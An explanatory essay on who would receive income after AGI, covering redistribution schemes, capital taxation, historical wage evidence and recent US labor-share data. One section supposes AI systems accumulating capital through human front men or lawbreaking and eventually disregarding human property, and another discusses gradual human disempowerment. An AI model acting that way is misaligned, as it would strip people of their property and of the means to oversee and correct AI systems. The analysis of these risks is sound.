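Economic models usually take ownership and law as given, so a family that owns 1% of the world's capital receives 1% of the capital income, however large that income becomes. In practice, owners need courts to recognize their claims and police to enforce them, and people who own little depend on taxes and transfers that a government could change. AGI could make redistribution much easier to afford, but it could also remove some of the reasons governments have had to redistribute.

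### Ways to spread the income

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the main schemes by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income:

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | The owners, within the law |
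| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from a public fund | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Each person, as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines, and a device to shut them down | Each person, physically |

Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy. They also mention universal basic services, such as free food and housing, but few people propose those.

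Control matters because a basic income lasts only as long as the government keeps paying it. To fund it, the government has to tax firms within its reach, whereas shareholders receive dividends wherever a firm moves. Kill switches would let people stop production, much as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho concede that such ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous, and they include the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

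People could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead. Some people would save too little, or trust that the next check will always come. Each person's ownership benefits others, because wide ownership makes it harder for the very rich to dominate politics. Finally, a large public fund could invest in private firms that small savers can't.

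Fast growth would also shrink a basic income relative to average income if the payment rose only with prices. A payment that started at 20% of average income would be worth 0.14% of it after 30 years if average income grew 18% a year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests tying the payment to total output or capital, and predicts that owners would lobby for slower increases. Basic capital grows with the economy automatically, but ownership would become concentrated again unless people could neither sell their holdings nor add to them.

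Shares are legal claims, just as benefits are, so a government that could stop a monthly check could also tax dividends at 100% or cancel the shares. Basic capital therefore protects people better against a government that gradually neglects them than against a hostile one. Even a kill switch would protect people only if the police couldn't take it from them.

### Proposals from 2021 to 2026

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed an "American Equity Fund". Each year, large companies would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. Every adult citizen would receive an annual payment in cash and shares, which he thought could reach about $13,500 within ten years.

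OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) returns to the idea of a public fund. According to The Next Web (2026), its proposals include a national wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance, taxes on automated labor, and trials of a 32-hour week. The Decoder reports that they also include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed putting 50% of AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). The fund would hold about $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay. The essay also notes that President Trump has been willing to take government stakes in companies such as Intel. In a July survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock (Stanciuc, 2026,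 *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund, which *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) presents as a way to help build the machines and share the wealth.

Sanders's $7 trillion fund would hold about $20,000 per American. At a return of 4%, it would pay each person roughly $800 a year. For it to pay $40,000, the AI companies would have to become 50 times as valuable. So the fund would work like insurance, paying little unless AI companies came to dominate the economy. But it might hold the wrong assets, because in *Redistributive Policies* the owners of robots and compute eventually receive the income, not the owners of AI software. A fund would be safer if it held all kinds of capital.

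Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owned half of these companies would lose money if it regulated them strictly.

### Taxing capital

Without a large transfer of shares, redistribution after AGI would have to rely mainly on taxing capital or its income. Trammell and Patel expect this to be harder than it is today, because investors could move their capital more easily. Investors usually move capital by letting a factory wear out and building the next one abroad, rather than by shipping the factory itself.

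Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment then goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests all of it, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months. The shift would be faster if equipment wore out or became obsolete quickly. Investors could also build robot factories almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

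Governments can pressure tax havens today because the havens' economies are small. In 2010, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But if capital could grow without workers, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a lasting tax would need international agreement. AI might help governments monitor and enforce such an agreement, but they call this a "tenuous hope".

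Taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does today, since growth would come mainly from reinvestment. Suppose an economy has $100 trillion of capital that earns 20% a year. Owners reinvest 90% of their income after tax, and the government gives the revenue to people who spend all of it:

| Tax on capital income | Growth per year | Transfers at the start | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
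|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.2% | $2 trillion | $9 trillion | $181 trillion | $3,642 trillion |
| 40% | 10.8% | $8 trillion | $22 trillion | $173 trillion | $1,349 trillion |

The higher tax gives people more for the first 29 years and less in every year after that. It would be hard to ask someone who has just lost a job to accept less for 29 years. The government could soften the trade-off by investing part of the revenue, which is an argument for a public fund. The example also leaves out the possibility that owners would reinvest a smaller fraction of their income if the tax were high.

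Other taxes avoid some of these problems:

- **Land and natural resources.** Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it there is. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than their share of income, which is only about 5% today.
- **Inheritance.** Trammell and Patel cite research finding that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing it should therefore discourage saving less than other capital taxes do.
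- **Consumption.** A constant tax on spending gives people no reason to spend now instead of later. But rich owners could wait for a government that lowered the tax, and it would miss any resources that AI systems used for their own purposes.
- **AI use.** Some economists propose a "token tax" on the use of AI models. *Redistributive Policies* finds that it would do little in the long run, because the paper assumes that hardware, rather than software, becomes scarce.
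- **Permits.** Thomas Larsen and colleagues propose a limit on the number of robots and chips, with the government auctioning permits to build them and paying the revenue to citizens. Owners would find this harder to evade, because they would pay before they built the machines.

Redistribution could also become easier in some ways. High taxes can discourage people from working hard or starting companies today, but that would matter much less if machines did the work and ran the companies. Trammell and Patel add that people consider income from capital, especially inherited capital, less deserved than pay, so voters might be more willing to tax it.

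There is little direct evidence on how these effects would balance out, and no government has tried to tax capital that could multiply without workers. Rich countries generally tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages. This fits the idea that mobile capital is hard to tax, but governments also keep these rates low to encourage saving.

### Whether people would keep political power

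Trammell and Patel say redistribution should get easier "as long as democracy lasts". But democracy might depend on governments needing their citizens. A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy, and one that relies on an army has a reason to keep its soldiers loyal. AGI could remove both reasons. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people poorly.

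In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people influence governments by voting, but also by being needed. Citizens pay most of the taxes, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials and judges use discretion in applying the law. AI could weaken each of these checks without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments and companies would hand over more decisions to AI because they feared losing to rivals that did. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice and for carrying out policy, and voters would have little leverage left.

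Redistribution could make this worse. If most people lived on government payments, the government would control their income just when it no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", since the economy would then serve people only if the government did. Sanders's fund could have the same problem, because a government funded by AI dividends would depend on its citizens about as little as an oil state does.

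Outsiders could also lose their main way of gaining influence. Money can't easily buy the best scientists or founders today, so a talented person without money can still become rich or powerful. If anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of the best AI scientist, existing wealth would be a much larger advantage. Social mobility could then become very low, even if everyone lived comfortably.

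Oil states provide the closest evidence, and it is mixed. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend oil money on welfare when they face a serious threat of revolt. This partly supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry, because robot police could remove that threat.

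Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil, now has a public fund worth over $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. So having strong institutions before the money arrives probably helps. But oil states are a weak guide to AGI, because even the richest of them needs people to run its ministries and army, and a state with AGI might not.

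Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. They explain how this support can be stable even if taxpayers are selfish. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that punish the cheat, and the others keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. But this equilibrium isn't guaranteed, and a shock could upset it.

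Pensions show that, in a society that still runs on human work, a group can keep its income after it stops working. They are weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody's work is needed, because other people's work pays for much of the support the elderly receive. The elderly also vote in large numbers and have worked and paid taxes, and most workers expect to be old one day.

Trammell and Patel also argue that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed for production. AI might give many people that ability, for example by helping them engineer viruses. They don't want anyone to threaten the world with a virus, but they think people could find a safer way to keep real power widely shared. They compare this with exercise. When work stopped keeping people fit, the solution was to go to the gym rather than return to physical labor.

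Kulveit replied in a comment under their essay that biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they would be a weak threat against a state that ran on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to control its population more tightly or shrink it. He expects the chance of a successful revolt to fall as surveillance improves. His reply seems convincing about biological weapons, but less so about sabotage of power lines or data centers, which such a state would need.

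Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it, so the society they describe slides toward disaster without serious opposition. People act on what they expect, as in a bank run, so they could resist long before AI made them powerless. There are some early signs of such resistance. Byrne notes that politicians as different as Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, have called for a halt to new data centers.

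Resistance might not lead to a fairer division of the gains. It could produce new taxes and public ownership, or just drive data centers to another country. Jedlička expects the anticipation of AGI to cause major social conflict. His argument is strongest for the next few years, when governments and companies still need people. It gives less reason to expect people to win back power after they have lost it, so the timing of reform could matter a great deal.

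### Whether AI systems would end up with the wealth

All of these schemes assume that people own the capital. *Redistributive Policies* also considers an economy in which AI systems control a growing share of it. Companies might let AI manage their profits because doing so helps them compete. AI systems could also gain legal personhood, operate through human front men, or break the law. People might keep their property, but the AI-run economy would grow so much faster that people's share of all capital would tend to zero.

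For people in any one country, this would have the same effect as foreigners owning the capital. Inequality among people might even fall, because they would all be left with the slower part of the economy. If the two economies then competed for land, energy or minerals, AI systems might stop respecting human property altogether, in which case no tax policy would help.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, explains how people could lose their share peacefully. He compares them with Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. They lost their dominance over the next century or two because most of the growth was in new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and much of that capital belonged to new owners.

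Owning a piece of everything would solve this problem, but Millidge doubts that people could do it, since index funds miss most new companies. Human investors also wouldn't know exactly what each new AI business was worth, so they would sometimes charge too little for the capital it used. AI systems could save the difference and invest it. Managers usually know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers could widen that gap even where people remained the legal owners.

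Millidge argues that even small losses would add up. If people lost 1% of their share in each round of investment, they would have 37% left after 100 rounds. If they lost half each time, they would have less than 1% after seven. But this assumes that nothing ever flows back. Suppose human-owned and AI-owned capital grow equally fast, people lose a fraction *a* of their capital to AI systems each year, and a fraction *b* of the AI systems' capital returns to people through taxes or purchases. The human share then settles at

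$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If people lose 5% of their capital to AI systems each year and get back 1% of the AI systems' capital through taxes, they eventually hold a sixth of all capital. If they get back 5%, they hold half. So a steady loss isn't enough to reduce their share to nothing, as long as they can still tax the AI systems.

A commenter under the essay points out that wealth might not leak away from owners if their AI systems reliably worked for them, just as the aristocrats would have kept their position if the industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. Another notes that many heirs of European nobles are still rich, though others reply that most noble families are no longer prominent. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats had legal rights and goals of their own. Today's AI systems can't legally own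 property, and whether future ones will have their own goals depends partly on the people who build them.

Millidge thinks people could keep control by preventing AI systems from pursuing long-term goals independently, and he sees little commercial reason to build systems that do. A commenter disagrees, arguing that an employee who can work toward a distant goal is usually worth more than one who can't. Companies may therefore want AI with the abilities that would let it run a business for itself.

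Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, even with a smaller share. He also thinks their political power would outlast their economic power, so governments could keep paying for welfare. That would require people to keep control of the government after AI systems came to own most of what it taxes.

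## Historical evidence: who gained from earlier technologies

Earlier machines also replaced human work, and economic historians have measured who gained from several of them. The best-studied case is Britain's Industrial Revolution, when workers' living standards improved little for decades. Historians still disagree about how long this lasted and who gained in the meantime.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists who grew rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, largely agrees with him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen calculates profit as GDP minus wages and land rents. On this measure, capital's share of income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth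 century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. The new inventions made workers more productive, which had the same effect as adding workers, so capital became scarce relative to labor. Neither could easily replace the other, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2 in 1810. Most industries had only one practical way of doing the work, and each new job in a growing city also required housing and streets. Scarce capital therefore earned high returns, and its owners reinvested about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. Investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century, capital had caught up and wages began to rise with output. When Allen simulates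 the same period without population growth, the pause disappears, because investors have fewer new workers to equip.

If Allen is right, the pause is a poor guide to full automation, even though capital's share of income rises in both. British capital owners gained because capital was scarce, and as they built more of it, they needed more workers. If production were fully automated, owners could add capital without needing workers.

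### The dispute over wages

Allen's 12% comes from an index of pay and prices by the historian Charles Feinstein, and others have produced very different figures. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year instead of by the day. Gregory Clark built a new index of consumer prices. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares the results:

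| Estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real earnings, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | 47% |
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer estimates | 38% |

Clark's figures show almost no lag. Allen replies that Clark's series still shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. He also thinks Clark overestimates GDP in 1801, and so underestimates its later growth, because Clark relied on rents for newly let property. These rise faster than average rents during inflation.

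Crafts makes a different objection, which holds even if Allen is right about pay. Workers' living standards depend on the prices of what they buy, but labor's share of income depends on the prices of what they make. Suppose a mill's workers produce twice as much cloth and the price of cloth halves. The mill's revenue stays the same, so if pay doesn't change, neither does labor's share. But workers who spend most of their wages on bread and rent are hardly better off. People who buy a lot of cloth gain more, and many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44%.

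Using the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts finds that labor's share barely changed:

| Share of GDP | Labor | Land | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 1800 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 1840 | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| 1860 | 60% | 9% | 31% |

On these figures, capital owners gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Allen's 2009 estimate of labor's share in 1860 is only 44%, well below the others that Crafts reports. Allen's later work, which uses tables of income by social class, puts the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. So the evidence for a large fall in labor's share is weak. The evidence that living standards lagged is stronger, since Crafts also finds that output per worker rose 44% between 1770 and 1840 while workers' purchasing power rose only 27%.

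The gains to be shared were also small at first. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* compares all the steam power in use in Britain in 1830 to that of about 1,000 modern cars. Crafts estimates that steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. If AGI raised output much faster, Allen's wage lag and Crafts's stable shares would not be reliable guides to its effects.

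Averages also hide large changes in particular trades. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes how cheap machine-spun yarn first raised the demand for weavers. According to Crafts, handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, before adjusting for prices. Then power looms arrived, and by 1830 pay was back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Meanwhile, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, but few of those jobs can have gone to middle-aged weavers.

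### Inventors, builders and users

In a 2004 paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of innovations in US business between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers as lower prices. An innovator profits when its costs fall by more than its prices, but the extra profit shrinks as competitors copy the innovation. Using data on productivity, prices and profits, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and judged that this profit shrank by about 20% a year. At those rates, the inventor of a process that saves $100 a year would make $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $35 in total, while the process keeps saving $100 every year.

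This estimate is good evidence against assuming that whoever builds AGI would keep most of its value. But Nordhaus measured only the extra profit from innovation, not the ordinary return on factories and equipment, so his result doesn't show how capital and labor would split income. It also reflects an economy in which most innovations were fairly easy to copy. If only one or two companies could build the best AI systems, they might keep much more than 2%.

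Railway builders often did badly as well. British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then lost more than half of their peak value by 1850, though the tracks remained useful to passengers, manufacturers and farmers. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated in 2016 that US farmland would have been worth 60% less in 1890 without railroads. Competing lines could reduce a railway's profits, but the supply of farmland beside the tracks was fixed, so landowners were in a better position to keep the gains.

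Sometimes the company that gains most from an invention is one that owns what the invention needs to reach customers. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but left the business within about eight years of entering the US market. The economist David Teece explained in 1986 that competitors could copy the scanner, and that hospitals needed training and repairs, which competitors such as General Electric were better equipped to provide. He called such capabilities "complementary assets". For AGI, these assets might include power plants, chip factories or access to customers, and their owners could gain more than the developers.

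### The long stability of the labor share

The US labor share averaged a little over 60% between 1947 and 2000, then began to fall. Trammell and Patel say the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% throughout their recorded history. They argue that this stability would be a strange coincidence if machines could easily replace workers. If production needs both, the stability is no more surprising than people spending equal amounts on left and right shoes.

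A stable share doesn't prove this by itself. If technology raises workers' productivity at the same rate as capital per worker grows, capital per unit of effective labor stays constant, and so do the shares, whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

Trammell and Patel therefore add other evidence. Among equally advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor limits production. If robots and workers did the same work, a firm with 1,000 robots and 100 workers would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% more efficient as from making the workers 1% more efficient. Finally, if capital could already produce without workers, each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady.

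Direct estimates of the elasticity agree with them. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) reviews 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejects a value of 1. The simplest explanation for a value below 1 is that most machines need someone to run them.

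The individual estimates vary widely, partly because researchers use different methods. Measuring how firms respond to wages should in theory give the same answer as measuring how they respond to the cost of capital, but Knoblach and Stöckl (2019) note in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* that studies based on wages usually find higher values.

The true value may be even lower than Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke suggest. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They found that researchers and journals preferred positive, statistically significant results. A study with noisy data can produce such a result only if its estimate is large, so the published average is too high. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight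 to the methods that Gechert and colleagues prefer lowers it further to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.6.

In the standard formula, an elasticity below 1 also means that output is zero without workers, while an elasticity above 1 lets machines produce alone. AGI could move the economy from the first case to the second, because the elasticity isn't fixed. Knoblach and Stöckl conclude that it depends on technology, what people buy and institutions. In the 1760s, for example, English and Indian weavers used similar looms even though English wages were much higher, according to Allen. A century later, high-wage countries used power looms and poor countries still used handlooms, because inventors had created a new way to replace labor with capital.

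### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three "modes" of growth described the data well: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew at a roughly constant rate within each mode, and about a hundred times faster than in the mode before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" that a new mode could begin within a century and double output every few days or weeks.

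Estimates of how fast output would double after the next transition depend heavily on how one measures the last one, from farming to industry. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says that world output now doubles about every 15 years, some 60 times faster than under farming. He thinks industrial growth is still speeding up and will eventually reach a doubling time of about six years, or 150 times faster than farming. Output in the next growth mode would double every three months if the 60-fold jump is repeated from today's rate, or every 15 days if the 150-fold jump is repeated from the eventual rate.

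There are only two transitions to extrapolate from, and the early data are very rough. In an article for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman writes that Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. But scholars estimate ancient output from sources such as Chinese and Roman censuses, so the early part of the curve mostly reflects population.

In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman also objects that Hanson never specified what kind of errors his model allows. Without such a rule, he says, even the Manhattan skyline could count as fitting the model, because any mismatch could be treated as error. In Roodman's own model, growth accelerates continuously instead of in jumps. This model also fits imperfectly, since based on data up to 1700, it gives only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was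 in 1820. He therefore takes the idea of jumps seriously, but knows of no simple theory that explains why they would happen. Garfinkel suspects that growth before modern times was too messy for any simple curve to describe.

Another commenter describes how gradual change could produce a jump in growth. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it hardly affects total growth while it is tiny. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points a year, and soon afterwards ten. This is a reason to expect faster growth from AI that doesn't depend on counting past revolutions.

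Even if Hanson is right about growth, his curves don't show who would benefit. In the farming era, most of the extra output fed a larger population instead of making people richer. Crafts cites estimates that before industrialization, England could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820, the population grew by 1.13% a year and real wages still rose slightly. The slow wage gains of Engels' pause therefore look better compared with that earlier limit than with the growth in output.

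### Horses, and why people might be different

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their importance in production the way horses did when tractors arrived. Horses remained in demand for most of the Industrial Revolution. Railways replaced them on long journeys but created many short ones to and from stations. The number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, before motor vehicles took over the short journeys too. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from over 21 million in 1900 to about 3 million in 1960. Clark, the historian who is optimistic about workers' wages during industrialization, pointed out in 2007 that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer covered the cost of their feed.

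Nobody could have predicted from the horses' century of growing employment what would happen once engines could do all their work. Their decline also resembles the effect of "labor-depleting" technology in Trammell and Korinek's model, since people invested in trucks and garages instead of carts and stables.

One objection to the comparison with horses is that horses could do only a few kinds of work, whereas displaced weavers, or at least their children, found new jobs. But machines couldn't yet do those jobs, or the ones that Thompson's farmworkers moved into. In 2015, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee raised the stronger objections that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote, and often want to deal with other people. These differences matter whatever machines can do, but they protect only people who own capital or whose votes still count.

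In every earlier case, production still needed people. Britain's new mills and railways needed workers, so the investment that made owners rich eventually raised wages too. Under full automation, investment would no longer raise wages in this way. Competition could still pass gains on to customers through lower prices, as it did in Nordhaus's data, but only if they had an income.

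## National data from 2025 and 2026: pay, wealth and jobs

The US economy still depends on human work, but workers in American businesses now receive a smaller share of the income than at any time since 1947. So far, most of the evidence points to causes other than AI, so the drop may not be the start of the shift that Trammell and Patel predict.

### What the labor share covers

In September 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Its third-quarter figure of 53.0% is also described as the lowest, so revisions must have raised the second-quarter figure. The share probably kept falling, since Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, had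 already reported a record low of 54.1% for the first quarter.

This number covers only nonfarm business, which leaves out government, nonprofit institutions, farms and households (including the rental value of homes people own and live in). Press reports often misdescribe it. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) calls it a share of GDP, and EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) calls it a share of national income. People who run their own unincorporated businesses don't pay themselves a wage, so the statisticians assume they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

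A different measure does cover the whole economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that this year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Gross domestic income is all the income that production generates, and in theory it equals GDP. But this measure doesn't count any of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

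Tariffs complicate both measures. Suppose a business adds $100 of value, of which workers receive $55 and the owner $45. If a new tariff raises its prices by $4 and the government collects all of it, workers' measured share drops from 55% to 52.9%, although they and the owner receive the same amounts as before. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, excludes such taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). He finds that the labor share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and hasn't fallen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. His data end in the first quarter of 2026, just before the record low of 52.8%.

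| Measure | Coverage | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Nonfarm business, with an estimate for the self-employed | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Employee compensation | Whole economy, employees only | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Prakken | Private nonfarm business, without tariffs and similar taxes | No decline from late 2022 to early 2026 |

### Why it has fallen

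The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple formula for changes in the labor share:

$$\text{change in labor share} \approx \text{growth of hourly pay} - \text{inflation} - \text{productivity growth}$$

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay in the business sector (including farms) rose 3.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the prices of what businesses produce rose 4.7% and productivity rose 2.1%. The labor share therefore fell by about 3.3%, or nearly two percentage points.

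Productivity grew by an ordinary 2.1% over the past year, but inflation was unusually high at 4.7%. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, and pay had grown as fast as it actually did, the labor share would have fallen by only about 1%. So most of the fall came from prices rising faster than pay. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, describes a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. Higher oil prices raise an oil company's revenue but barely change its payroll, so this part of the fall has little to do with AI.

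The longer decline in the labor share needs a different explanation. Federal Reserve Governor Barr said in a speech published on November 12 that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. EconoTimes reports that he listed three explanations from the research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

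Part of the decline is an accounting change. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose work Bernstein describes, say that changes in tax law encouraged many business owners to take their earnings as profit instead of salary. If a doctor who owns a clinic cuts her salary from $400,000 to $150,000 and takes the other $250,000 as profit, the labor share falls although her work and income are the same. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline since 2000 to such changes, mostly in professional services, finance and health care. If the labor share has fallen from about 62% to 53%, that leaves six percentage points to explain. Barr also says that a downward trend remains after adjustments, whereas Imas told Patel that it disappears. The reclassified income goes mostly to people near the top, so correcting for it raises labor's measured share but adds little to the typical worker's.

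Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes much of the rest to older technology. He told Roytburg that the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom and come from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and tighter hiring by companies that had hired too many people after the pandemic. In his view, AI has so far only added to the concentration of gains in a few firms. He thinks the labor share could fall below 50%. In the 1990s, too, a handful of companies gained first, but cheaper software then spread and wages rose. Roytburg sees no guarantee that the gains from AI will spread on the same timetable.

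Profits have risen in too many industries for AI to be the main cause. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax corporate profits at 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter, up from 5.8% in 2000. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303% in computers and electronics, 292% in chemicals (largely drugs) and 590% in fossil fuels, while GDP in current dollars rose 53.5%.

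Greater market power could explain such profits if firms can raise prices without losing customers to competitors, but the evidence for this is hard to separate from the evidence for automation. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital outside finance rose around the pandemic and stayed at the higher level. Better machines or higher prices for the same goods could each raise this return, because the calculation divides all profit by the value of the capital. AI is unlikely to have caused the rise, which came before most companies used it.

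Part of the argument that workers have lost bargaining power is that the labor share has recently fallen even while unemployment was low. Before 2000, Bernstein says, low unemployment usually helped workers win higher pay and a larger share of income. Inflation has contributed to the recent fall, since workers who can't quickly renegotiate their pay lose out when prices jump.

Prakken still expects AI to lower the labor share eventually. In some occupations, AI agents are close to perfect substitutes for workers, and they are rapidly getting cheaper. He regards a falling labor share as the "surefire marker" of agent adoption. But the share can fall for any of the reasons above, so a fall wouldn't show that companies had adopted agents.

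AI could also hurt workers without replacing any of them. The economist Paul Krugman argues that AI investment crowds out sectors that employ more people. Data centers compete with homebuilders for credit and electricians, for example, but need few staff once they are finished. Roytburg notes that high interest rates are hurting housing, which fits this argument. But she also cites a Chicago manager who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centers. If that is right, some of the workers building data centers would otherwise be idle, so AI investment isn't taking them from other sectors.

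### Who owns the wealth

Barr's November speech also used the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks households what they own and owe. EconoTimes gives the main results:

| Group | Share of US household wealth |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 0.1% | One sixth |
| Wealthiest 1% | About a third |
| Wealthiest 10% | Nearly three quarters |
| Poorer half | About 2% |

The median household has $215,000 in wealth, and it takes $16.3 million to be in the top 1%. Barr roughly estimates that the 400 richest people hold 4% of all wealth, about twice as much as the poorer half of the country and up from 3% in 2022. In his July speech, Barr put the wealthiest tenth's share at only 59%, but that figure came from another Federal Reserve dataset, the Distributional Financial Accounts, and wealth didn't become that much more concentrated in four months.

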